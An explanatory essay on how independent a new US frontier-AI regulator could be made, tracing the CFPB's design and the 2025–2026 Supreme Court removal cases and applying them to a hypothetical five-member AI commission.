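# How independent a new US regulator can be: removal protection, funding and legal durability, applied to frontier AI

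## What makes a regulator independent, and how the CFPB was built to be so

Independent agencies are federal bodies that carry out laws outside the president's full control. For most of their history, they were set apart by a statute that kept the president from dismissing their heads over policy. Congress created the first one, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate the railroads. It was initially part of the Interior Department, where the Secretary had to approve its hires, salaries and expenses, but Congress moved it out two years later. Once Congress had strengthened it, the commission became the model for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 and several others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB),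 which Congress set up in 2010 to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, is also an independent agency.

The same design question now applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a national standards body for such models. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Whoever drafts the charter of such a body has to decide how much a president can influence its decisions.

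The example commission is an invented regulator with five members on staggered seven-year terms and a yearly budget of $200 million. It reviews frontier models before release, tests models, writes rules, imposes penalties, keeps an incident database and can order a model withdrawn. Suppose three members want to block a new model whose developer has friends in the White House. What can the president do about it?

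### How a president controls an agency

Control over a regulator begins with who appoints its officials. Principal officers are senior officials, such as commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Inferior officers hold some government authority but work under a principal officer's supervision, and Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint them without a Senate vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The example commission's five members would be principal officers. The head of its testing laboratory, who signs off on results but answers to the members, would probably be an inferior officer, and most of the engineers would be ordinary employees. On many commissions the president also picks the chair, who usually runs the staff. President Trump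 named a new FTC chair on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, while Democrats still held three of the five seats.

The power to dismiss matters more, because it gives the president's other instructions their force. A cabinet secretary serves at will, so the president can dismiss the secretary for any reason. For-cause removal protection is a law letting the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Courts never settled how bad the conduct must be. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014), Congress has indicated that it must amount to some kind of misconduct, which a policy disagreement does not. *The Three Permissions* (Manners and Menand, 2021) argues that neglect and malfeasance cover a failure to carry out official duties faithfully, while inefficiency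 covers waste and ineptitude. It also argues, contrary to the usual reading, that a fixed term of years already barred dismissal and the three grounds were narrow exceptions to that bar. On any of these readings, a vote to block a well-connected company's model would not have been cause for dismissal.

A president can also tell an agency what to do. The statutes do not expressly stop a president from using political influence on independent agencies, according to a legal note by the Congressional Research Service. But removal protection made it safer for commissioners to refuse, because they could hear the president out, vote the other way and keep their jobs.

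Under Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993, executive agencies must send significant proposed and final regulations to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget and management staff. The agency must set out each rule's costs and benefits and explain how it promotes the president's priorities. Clinton exempted independent agencies, but no statute backed the exemption, and President Trump ended it by executive order on 18 February 2025. The order required the agencies to create a White House liaison post, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Is Coming for US Independent Regulators*. The order also directed OMB to set performance standards for agency heads and report to the president on their progress, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *US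 Policy and Regulatory Alert*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission nevertheless moved to propose a rule on lithium-ion batteries without White House approval. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members on 8 May.

A drafter who wants an exemption from White House review to outlive one administration must therefore at least put it in the statute. Without an exemption, the example commission's general rules would be subject to OIRA's review, but its decision about a single model would normally fall outside that review because it would be an order, not a rule.

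OMB also stands between an agency and Congress. Most agencies send their budget requests to OMB, which can change them before they reach Congress. Congress then passes an appropriation, a law that authorizes spending from a particular source of public money for specified purposes. The example commission's $200 million could therefore be cut in the president's budget and again by Congress. Congress has let some agencies submit their requests to it and to OMB at the same time, and has taken others out of the yearly process. Of the eight federal financial regulators, only the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, depend on Congress to set their budgets. OMB also reviews agencies' testimony and draft bills, a practice called legislative clearance, unless a statute exempts the agency.

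The president can also influence an agency through its lawsuits. Unless Congress has provided otherwise, the Justice Department conducts an agency's litigation, and the attorney general decides which claims to file and how to defend the agency's policies. If a developer ignored a withdrawal order, the example commission might have the votes, evidence and legal grounds to sue, but the Justice Department could decline to file the case. Some agencies can use their own lawyers in court, often with limits. The FTC, for example, may represent itself before the Supreme Court only if the solicitor general, the government's chief advocate there, authorizes it or declines to take the case.

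The president can also influence an agency by filling vacancies. When a Senate-confirmed post falls empty, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally lets the president fill it for a limited time, without a new Senate vote, with a Senate-confirmed official from elsewhere in government or a senior employee of the same agency. The act does not cover seats on the multimember commissions that run independent agencies, so an empty seat on the example commission would ordinarily stay empty until the Senate confirmed someone. An agency with a single head is therefore more exposed to this kind of influence.

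No one safeguard makes an agency independent. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed federal agencies for features such as removal protection, multimember structure, partisan balance, and control over budgets and litigation, and found no single feature that distinguishes the independent ones. Whether an agency sits inside a department is also a poor guide. The Small Business Administration is outside every department but generally follows the president's policies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, but the law bars the Treasury Secretary from delaying its rules or intervening in its cases.

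### The 2010 design of the CFPB

The CFPB grew out of the Senate Banking Committee's diagnosis of the 2008 financial crisis. In *Senate Report 111-176*, the committee faulted Congress for dividing consumer protection among seven federal regulators. Bank supervisors put banks' soundness ahead of consumer protection. Lenders with the weakest oversight attracted more business, which put pressure on other lenders' regulators to relax their oversight. The committee wanted a single agency devoted solely to consumer protection.

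The bill that the Obama administration offered in June 2009 would have created an agency resembling an ordinary commission. As *Financial Regulatory Reform* (Carpenter and Jickling, 2010) describes it, the president would appoint four board members, with Senate consent, to staggered five-year terms with for-cause protection, and the head of a planned bank supervisor would hold a fifth seat. The agency would be funded by appropriations and possibly by fees from the firms it oversaw. Elizabeth Warren, the law professor who had first proposed the agency, had also imagined a multimember body, as two judges noted in a dissent in *PHH v. CFPB*, a later challenge to the bureau (opinion reproduced by Cetient). The House passed a bill with a commission by 223 votes to 202 in December 2009. The Senate's bill, passed 59 to 39 the following May, had a single director and placed the bureau in the Federal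 Reserve System, and the final law kept both of these features.

Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection*, the director serves a five-year term, stays on until a successor takes over, and could be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Because a presidential term is four years, a new president would often inherit a predecessor's director and have to wait to replace them, which guarded the bureau against changing course with each change of president.

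By law, the CFPB's money comes from the Federal Reserve, which must transfer the amount the director finds "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly cap (PolicyRisk, *Title 12, §5497*). This was meant to protect the bureau from Congress and the lobbies that work on it. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, backed the Senate's funding language in 2010 because it would limit big banks' influence over the bureau's rules. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Rise Economy v. Vought* summarizes a later court brief by members of Congress, including Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, who had steered the law through the Senate and the House. They gave a broader reason, writing that unsteady funding of financial regulators had helped cause the financial crisis.

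Putting the bureau inside the Federal Reserve System kept it out of any cabinet department. But the Federal Reserve also supervises banks, which created a risk the Senate committee had described at length. The law therefore limits the Federal Reserve's control over the bureau. The Federal Reserve's board may not intervene in the bureau's cases, appoint or remove its staff, merge it with another office, or delay its rules. No other federal official may require the director to clear testimony to Congress in advance, as long as the testimony states that the views are the director's own. The Senate's plan did leave other regulators one check, a veto over the bureau's rules by two-thirds of a new council of bank regulators, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's comparison of the competing bills.

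The CFPB got a single director, although the administration and the House had both started from a commission. Frank said he had never preferred the commission. In statements collected in the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Selected Quotes*, he recalled accepting it as a compromise with Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee, who wanted to protect the FTC, because he lacked the votes to refuse. When the Senate's single director reached the conference between the two chambers, he accepted it "without a fight". Brad Miller, a co-author of the House legislation, remembered Frank arguing that the bureau would be in turf battles with the OCC, which has one head, and that five commissioners would be slow to respond to new industry practices.

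Warren changed her mind after studying how other agencies had performed. In a 2015 article on Common Dreams, *The Banking Industry's Transparent Attempt to Weaken the CFPB*, she blamed the SEC's inaction before the crisis on its politicized commission. More than five years after the 2010 law, the SEC still had not finished over 30 rules that the law required, partly because of partisan bickering among its members. These accounts date from 2014 and 2015, when Republicans were pressing to replace the director with a commission, and the speakers were defending their own work. Frank's version is still believable because he admits in it that he once lacked the votes.

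Choosing a single director had drawbacks. A commission tends to be more independent of the president than a single director, whose views usually match those of the president who picked him. A commission can also keep working after losing a member, provided enough members remain to act. The CFPB had no director when it opened in July 2011. Levitin (2011), a law professor, told the Senate Banking Committee that until it had one, the Treasury Secretary would run the bureau and could enforce existing consumer laws and examine banks, but could not examine other lenders or use the bureau's new rulemaking authority. President Obama installed the first director, Richard Cordray, in January 2012 by a recess appointment, which bypasses the Senate, and opponents disputed its validity.

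The succession was also disputed when Cordray left in November 2017. By law, the deputy director, whom the director picks, becomes acting director in the director's "absence or unavailability". Cordray appointed a deputy director to take over, but President Trump named his own budget director, Mick Mulvaney, and a federal judge refused to block Mulvaney's appointment. The Supreme Court struck down the director's removal protection in 2020.

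On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal at will, but the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors (Paul, Weiss, 2026). For-cause protection, usually the first choice of those drafting independent agencies, is therefore unavailable to almost any new regulator that writes and enforces binding rules.

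### Whether an AI regulator should be insulated at all

The other controls are still partly open to legislation, so the argument over insulation has not gone away.

Supporters of independence want rules to stay stable from one administration to the next. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, stressed that ordinary Americans and regulated firms had come to rely on independent agencies. Paul, Weiss expects policy to shift more often now that presidents can replace an agency's leaders. If the example commission's terms were evenly spaced, one seat would open about every 17 months. A president who had to wait for terms to end could not fill a third seat, and so appoint a majority, until almost three years into a four-year term. A president who can remove commissioners at will can dismiss all of them on the first day, though the Senate must still confirm their replacements. The difference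 is considerable for a developer whose next model takes a year or more to plan and train.

Another standard reason for independence, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that experts with some distance from politics can use what they know and make decisions that are unpopular now but sound later. This reason seems to apply to frontier AI because measurement is so hard. Nguyen and colleagues point out that benchmarks saturate, that test results carry uncertainty nobody reports, and that a one-time certificate means little for a system that keeps changing. But the Service also notes that scholars think it virtually impossible to take all politics out of administration, because discretion always involves some judgment. Even with good tests, deciding how much risk the public should bear from a model requires that kind of judgment.

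Favoured companies can also put pressure on a regulator, either through the White House, as in the example commission's case, or through its budget. Nguyen and colleagues worry most about funding. They compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid the credit-rating agencies before 2008, and they would let no industry money into the process that defines what "safe" means. This argument for independence from industry would apply even to an agency that took daily orders from the president. Removal protection addresses only pressure through the White House. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 2026 ruling, was concerned with that pressure when she called it vital for the Court to preserve the FTC's independence, in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*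 (2026).

Chief Justice Roberts made the case against independence in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). He argued that voters can punish a president for a bad regulator only if the president controls it. "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability," he wrote, quoting an earlier case. He added that insulated agencies do not escape politics, because Congress gains the influence the president loses. For support he quoted Justice Elena Kagan, one of the three dissenters, who had written as a law professor in 2001 that insulating administration from the president tends to enhance Congress's authority. A witness in the House Financial Services Committee's *The CFPB's Unconstitutional Design* (2017) argued that the CFPB had a worse problem because it answered to neither the president nor Congress.

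When Congress and the President lose influence over an agency, others may gain it, most likely the firms it regulates, according to the Congressional Research Service. This risk looks larger for frontier AI than for banking because there are few frontier AI companies, they employ most of the people who understand the systems, and they currently decide what outside testers may see.

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that develops AI policy, argues that agency independence was always partly an illusion, because commissioners faced penalties for defying a president and rewards for going along. He would protect only the fact-finding from political pressure. A scientific office in the Commerce Department and accredited private testers would measure what models can do, and elected or accountable officials would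 decide how to respond. For the example commission, that means protecting the testing staff and the incident database, and accepting that a president will have a say over whether to withdraw a model.

The scientific office Freedman has in mind already answers to the Commerce Secretary, so it has little protection from political pressure. A reader replying to the essay raised the harder problem of what would make an administration honour a measurement it dislikes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of two frontier models over a single reported jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The developer called the flaws minor and already known, and the two sides never settled the matter in public. Freedman's answer is to publish the findings, so that Congress, the states and the public can act on them even when the White House will not.

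## Whether the president can dismiss the regulator's leaders

Even if Congress created the example commission and gave its members the job protection that FTC commissioners once had, the president could ignore it. If three members voted to block a well-connected company's model, he could dismiss them the same day, and under current law no court would reinstate them. The Supreme Court settled this on 29 June 2026, but the FTC commissioners' protection had stopped working more than a year earlier.

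The only method of removal the Constitution mentions is impeachment. It also vests "the executive Power" in the president, requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and lets Congress create offices by law. The Supreme Court has had to work out the rest of the law on removal, and it has changed direction more than once over a hundred years.

### From Myers to Collins

The general rule that a president can dismiss executive officers comes from *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss certain postmasters. President Wilson dismissed one of them, Frank Myers, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for back pay. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that a president needs subordinates to execute the laws, so he must be able to dismiss those for whom he can no longer take responsibility.

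The 1876 statute required the Senate's consent for each dismissal, whereas a for-cause law leaves the decision to the president but limits the grounds for dismissal. Taft's language was broad enough to rule out both kinds of law, but the case before him involved only the Senate's role. That left the Court room to uphold a for-cause law as an exception nine years later.

President Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt dismissed him without giving a cause, two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor.

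Justice Sutherland limited *Myers* to "purely executive officers" and held that FTC commissioners were not among them. The commission filled in the details of the statute's ban on "unfair methods of competition" and wrote reports for Congress, which he called quasi-legislative work. It also advised courts on antitrust remedies, which he called quasi-judicial, and brought cases against companies, which he considered a mix of the two. He reasoned that an agency serving Congress and the courts in these ways did not need to answer to the president. He also argued that an official cannot be counted on to stand up to someone who can dismiss him.

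The Court applied the exception to a second commission in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). The War Claims Commission compensated Americans whom the enemy had imprisoned or interned in the Second World War. President Eisenhower dismissed one of its members to make way for his own choice. The statute contained no removal clause, but the Court inferred protection from the nature of the job, which was to judge claims without outside interference. After that, a removal clause could seem unnecessary. The SEC's founding law did not protect its commissioners from dismissal, but courts assumed for decades that they had the same protection as members of other independent commissions.

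The CFPB did not fit this pattern because it had a single protected director. In 2015 its director, Richard Cordray, raised a penalty against the mortgage lender PHH from about $6 million to $109 million, and PHH challenged his job protection. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with PHH in 2016 in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court. The full court reversed the panel on that point in January 2018. The majority reasoned that a president has no more trouble controlling one director than five commissioners. Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that commissioners restrain one another, whereas the CFPB's director had neither colleagues nor a president to restrain him.

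In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the CFPB director's protection from removal was unconstitutional. Relying on *Myers*, Chief Justice Roberts treated removal at will as the general rule and recognized only two exceptions, one for expert commissions like the FTC and one for inferior officers with limited duties. He declined to add a third for a single official who could write rules for a large part of the economy, decide cases and seek heavy penalties. The bureau's other safeguards counted against it, because the director's five-year term meant that some presidents might never choose a director, and funding from outside the yearly appropriations deprived the president of influence through the budget.

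In a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the bureau by turning it into a multimember agency. An agency built on that advice would have been very similar to the example commission. But under an opinion Roberts wrote six years later, that change would no longer fix the problem.

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection for the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and a small group of home loan banks. Shareholders in Fannie and Freddie had challenged the protection. Its defenders argued that the agency had much narrower powers than the CFPB and that its statute required only "cause" for dismissal, which seemed a milder limit. The Court rejected both arguments. Justice Alito wrote that the constitutional question did not depend on how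 much authority an agency had, and that even a modest limit on dismissing a sole director went too far. A frontier AI regulator might oversee only a handful of developers, but *Collins* gives drafters little reason to hope that courts will be lenient with a small agency.

### The dismissals of 2025

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding on lower courts, but he began dismissing commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service, his administration maintained that the statutory limits on removal were unconstitutional and that commissioners served at his pleasure like other officials.

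Within weeks of taking office, Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which hears unfair labor practice cases, and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against personnel decisions. He cited none of the reasons for removal that the statutes allow (NHPR, *Appeals court hands Trump a victory*, 2025). No president had previously removed a labor board member mid-term, according to the law firm Proskauer.

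On 4 and 6 March, federal judges ordered Harris and Wilcox back to work. An appeals panel then suspended those orders and the full D.C. Circuit revived them, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. On 9 April, Chief Justice Roberts suspended them again.

On 18 March, Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, by email. Bloomberg Government's *Democratic FTC Commissioners Sacked by Trump Administration* quotes the email as describing their continued service as "inconsistent with my Administration's priorities". A policy disagreement is not a cause for removal under the statute. Slaughter's term ran until September 2029 and Bedoya's until September 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Trump Removes Democratic Commissioners Bedoya and Slaughter at the FTC*. The dismissals left two Republicans on the five-seat commission.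 Bedoya later formally resigned, which ended his part of their lawsuit, and Slaughter continued it alone.

On 13 June a judge in Maryland reinstated the three Democrats Trump had dismissed from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Oust Top Consumer-Safety Officials* (2025). A member of the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which handles disputes between federal agencies and their unions, also won reinstatement but lost it on appeal. The Congressional Research Service counts dozens of dismissals in all, and lawsuits by members of at least eight independent agencies.

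Trial judges had little choice but to reinstate commissioners, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents. The government therefore asked the justices for stays, which suspend a lower court's order while an appeal goes on. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the Supreme Court granted one on 22 May in an unsigned two-page order. It found that the government was likely to show that both boards exercised considerable executive power, but left open whether they fell under an exception to the president's removal power. It also judged that letting a dismissed officer keep exercising executive power would harm the government more than losing the post would harm a wrongly removed officer.

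Stated in those terms, the comparison favours the president in nearly every dispute over a regulator. Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected that the Court should have weighed the public's interest in having the kind of board Congress designed, not just Wilcox's interest in keeping her job. She added that fourteen presidents had lived with such limits since 1935, so it was hard to see why this one could not wait a few more months for a full hearing.

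The Supreme Court gave even less explanation in the next case, *Trump v. Boyle* (2025). On 23 July it let the president remove the three product safety commissioners again, reasoning that the order in *Wilcox* controlled the outcome. Kagan complained that the majority was "layering nothing on nothing". Kavanaugh, by then a justice, agreed with the majority but thought the Court should also have taken the case for a full decision at once. He wrote that lower courts could not resolve the status of *Humphrey's Executor*, so leaving the matter with them only prolonged the uncertainty.

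Slaughter's case went the same way. A district judge ruled for her on 17 July, and on 2 September the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency. Roberts suspended it six days later. On 22 September the full Court confirmed the suspension and agreed to hear the case without waiting for the appeals court to finish. In December, three days before the argument, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the president in the suits by Wilcox and Harris, without declaring that *Humphrey's Executor* was no longer good law. According to Proskauer's summary, the panel relied on *Seila Law* to hold that Congress could not protect principal officers who wield substantial executive power from removal.

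Slaughter was out of office while the justices considered her case, even though the statute and a unanimous Supreme Court precedent supported her and she had won in both lower courts. A bill that relies on a doubtful legal theory to protect commissioners risks the same outcome, with officials removed before the courts rule. If the example commission lost two or three of its members for fifteen months, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

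### The majority's argument in Slaughter

Roberts, writing for six justices, began with the clause that vests the executive power in "a President". The delegates at the Constitutional Convention in 1787 knew of state governors who could act only with a council's consent. They considered a plural executive and rejected it so that the public would know whom to blame. The officers under the president were there to help him do his job. If they could use his power against his wishes, Roberts reasoned, there would in effect be several executives. The power to dismiss them prevents that.

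His main historical evidence is the "Decision of 1789", a debate in the First Congress over how a president could dismiss the head of the new foreign affairs department. Some members thought the Senate had to consent. Others thought Congress could decide who held the power. A third group, led by James Madison, held that dismissal was part of the executive power and already belonged to the president. The draft bill made the secretary "removable by the President". Madison's allies had those words struck out because they seemed to grant the president the power. They replaced them with a clause about who would keep the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary, which implied that he already had it. Congress took the same approach for the War and Treasury departments.

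Roberts then argued that the Court had been abandoning *Humphrey's Executor* for fifty years. In 1976 the justices had described suing to enforce the law as the president's business, and in 1983 they had classed agency rulemaking as executive. In 1988, in *Morrison v. Olson*, they had admitted that even the FTC of 1935 would now count as executive to some degree. Roberts concluded that nothing was left in Sutherland's category of "quasi" executive work, and that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties.

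Courts normally stand by past decisions, a principle called stare decisis. Before departing from one, they ask how well reasoned it was, whether it fits later cases, whether judges can apply it and who has relied on it. Roberts found that all four factors weighed against *Humphrey's Executor*. On whether judges could apply it, he listed the competing readings that lower-court judges had offered: that the case protected every multimember agency, only those with a balance of parties, only those with a little executive power, or only those that resembled the FTC as it stood in 1935.

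Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on its ability to protect agency leaders from dismissal when it created agency after agency. Roberts replied that this was the problem, because no branch can acquire another's constitutional power by holding on to it for long enough. In his view, the reliance that counted was that of voters on a president they can hold to account.

Applying all this to the FTC took Roberts about two pages. The commission administers some 80 statutes, and he identified three functions that each belong to the executive:

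- It writes rules with the force of law, such as those defining "unfair or deceptive" business practices.
- It investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and a company that disobeys its orders can face penalties before any court has heard the matter.
- It sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. Its case against Amazon ended in a $2.5 billion judgment in September 2025.

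Members of such a commission are the president's subordinates, and he can dismiss them at will. The example commission's model-testing rules, penalties and withdrawal orders have close counterparts in that list.

As a fallback, Slaughter proposed that courts uphold any job protection that Congress had reasonable grounds to enact. Roberts thought this would not limit Congress, because a wish for impartial decisions could then justify protecting the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department from dismissal by the president. Anyone who wants to bring back protected commissions will have to answer this objection, and neither Slaughter nor the dissent had a complete answer. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress had never tried this in the roughly ninety years that *Humphrey's Executor* had been law. She added that courts could still strike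 down a law that kept the president from doing his own constitutional job, such as in war or foreign affairs. That would protect the president's core powers, but only self-restraint would stop Congress from protecting officials across most of domestic government.

### The dissent, and how well the majority answers it

Sotomayor's dissent is mostly about history. Her best argument is that the House in 1789 was debating whether a president could dismiss an officer without the Senate's agreement. It never voted on whether Congress could limit his reasons, and none of the drafts addressed that question. She added that nearly every scholar who has studied the episode accepts this, including some who broadly sympathize with the majority's view. One of them, Saikrishna Prakash, concluded in 2006 that the Decision of 1789 did not deny Congress the authority to modify the removal power. Roberts also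 cited Prakash, for a 2023 article on how the 1789 statutes endorsed the president's power to remove.

Roberts answered that the two questions are the same. If dismissal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more regulate it than it can regulate pardons. Some early statements support him. Madison told the House that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" the power, and Chief Justice Marshall later described it as fixed in the Constitution. But Madison spoke for one of several factions, and the wording Congress passed was vague enough for members who disagreed with him to accept. Sotomayor also noted that the Constitution expressly gives the president the power to pardon but not the power to remove officials. The 1789 vote is fairly good evidence that presidents can dismiss a department head without the Senate's permission, but it is weaker evidence on for-cause laws,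 which did not yet exist.

The later record is also mixed. In 1790 the First Congress put the Chief Justice and the vice president on the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt, and the president could not dismiss either man from his main job. Roberts replied that a president could still have dropped them from the commission. According to Sotomayor, no president is known to have done so. She also cited Daniel Webster, who told the Senate in 1835 that Congress could set the terms on which officials held their posts. Roberts pointed out that by 1850 Webster described the president's removal power as settled and beyond Congress's control. Hamilton seems to have changed his mind too. In the *Federalist* essays he wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint", but in 1793 he counted removal among the president's own powers.

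Sotomayor put more weight on what happened after 1887, when Congress provided for the removal of Interstate Commerce Commission members for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Congress used the same or similar wording for customs appraisers in 1890, the Federal Reserve in 1913, the FTC in 1914 and many others, and more than a dozen presidents went along with it. She noted that the government could point to hardly any presidential objections apart from Roosevelt's dismissal of Humphrey. Roberts compared this history to that of the legislative veto, which let a single chamber cancel an executive action. Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law over 50 years before the Court struck them down in 1983.

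The comparison is inexact because the legislative veto broke an explicit rule about how bills become law, while the majority had no equally explicit text on dismissals. A long practice based on laws that presidents signed should count for more where the Constitution has no explicit rule. Roberts did give heavy weight to practice from the early republic. His reason for trusting practice from 1789 so much more than practice from 1914 is that early Congresses and presidents were interpreting a document they had helped to create.

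Sotomayor gave specific examples of Congress relying on *Humphrey's Executor*. Within weeks of that decision, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to include the kind of job protection the Court had just approved. That same year, Congress reaffirmed the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors after witnesses assured it that the decision provided ample legal grounds. She also argued that other safeguards depend on job protection. The FTC's statute allows no more than three members from one party, but that limit has little effect if the president can dismiss every member of the opposing party. The FTC had two commissioners left on the day of the new ruling.

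Roberts answered that reliance at the president's expense is not legitimate. But any precedent looks illegitimate to the judges who want to overrule it, and stare decisis exists to make them hesitate. Sotomayor made much the same point. Roberts had a stronger case for treating what Congress would have wanted as a question of severability, meaning whether the rest of a law survives when one part is struck down. But Congress cannot easily revise the bargain now. As Justice Gorsuch acknowledged in a concurrence, a president would probably veto any bill that took powers away from agencies he had just gained control over, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

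The dissent is strongest on the exceptions. The majority left the Federal Reserve's removal protection in place, in line with *Trump v. Cook*. Yet the Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, a power that looks executive by the standard the Court had just applied to the FTC. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. Sotomayor asked how closely a modern agency must resemble such a predecessor, and what happens when Congress gives it functions the predecessor never had. She also asked why Tax Court judges might keep their protection if deciding cases inside the executive branch is an exercise of executive power. Roberts replied only that the parties had not briefed that question.

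These gaps in the theory are serious and will probably produce years of litigation, but they offer very little to a drafter of AI legislation. An AI regulator had no counterpart in the 1790s, and a commission that reviews commercial products and fines their makers is much more like the FTC than like a central bank. Even if a future Court preferred Sotomayor's reading of 1789, it would have to overrule *Slaughter* before her view could protect a commissioner. That could take decades, given that *Humphrey's Executor* lasted 91 years.

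### The rule to draft by

The safe assumption is that the president can dismiss at will any director or commissioner whose agency writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in the name of the United States, even if it does only one of these. The FTC did all three, so the Court did not need to decide whether one alone would be enough. But the Congressional Research Service reads the opinion as treating each as an exercise of executive power that requires presidential control.

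Rewording the protection will not make it valid. The FTC had five members, a cap on seats for each party and staggered seven-year terms, and the Court still struck the protection down. After *Collins*, a milder standard such as plain "cause" would not help a sole director, and nothing in *Slaughter* suggests it would do more for a commissioner who exercises executive power. Manners and Menand's theory that a fixed term by itself prevents early dismissal is also unlikely to help much. Sotomayor relied on their work in describing early fixed-term offices, but Roberts read Madison as favouring terms of years that a president could cut short. The example commission can keep its seven-year terms, but they set only the latest date on which a member must leave.

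The ruling formally applies only to FTC commissioners. Dozens of other multimember agencies have similar removal protections, which the Congressional Research Service describes as being on precarious legal footing. The agencies most like the FTC make rules and enforce them against companies, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do. It is hard to see what argument their members still have against dismissal. Sotomayor expected most such bodies to become ordinary executive agencies.

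Some limits remain unsettled. Roberts said that all that was left of *Humphrey's Executor* was its observation about agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power", and he allowed that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work. He also declined to define executive power in full. Of the six, only Justice Thomas refused to join the part of the opinion containing most of these reservations, including those for the Federal Reserve and the Tax Court.

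The Court did not address inferior officers either, although it has twice upheld limits on dismissing certain kinds of them. Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to principal officers, since lower-ranking officials also exercise some executive power. At oral argument, the government did not deny that the logic of its position extended to inferior officers. Congress still has some precedent for limiting dismissal of the head of the example commission's testing laboratory, but it can no longer be confident that the precedent will hold.

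## Sorting an AI regulator's powers into those that can still be protected and those that cannot

The rulings of 29 June 2026 left four groups of federal officials with job protection or some chance of it: the Federal Reserve's governors, members of bodies that only investigate and report, judges on specialised courts, and officials who work under a head the president can dismiss. A drafter could try to fit all or part of an AI regulator into any of these groups, but the chances of success vary widely.

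### The Federal Reserve exception

In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused her of mortgage fraud for naming two homes as her principal residence in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump wrote that he no longer had confidence in her integrity. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. A district judge ordered that she stay in office while she sued, and five Supreme Court justices left that order in place in *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

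The government did not dispute that Congress could protect Federal Reserve governors from removal without cause. It argued instead that courts could not review the president's finding of cause, that almost any doubt about an official's conduct or fitness would count as cause, and that no judge could keep a dismissed governor in office during her case. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that accepting any one of these arguments would turn for-cause protection into at-will employment.

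Roberts did not fully define "cause", but he set a "substantial threshold" for it. Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether it makes her unfit for the post or the president just wants someone more congenial. He tied this threshold to the history and role of the Federal Reserve, which sets its own budget, shares decisions with privately owned regional banks, and has to look independent as well as be independent. Another agency with "for cause" in its statute cannot count on the same reading.

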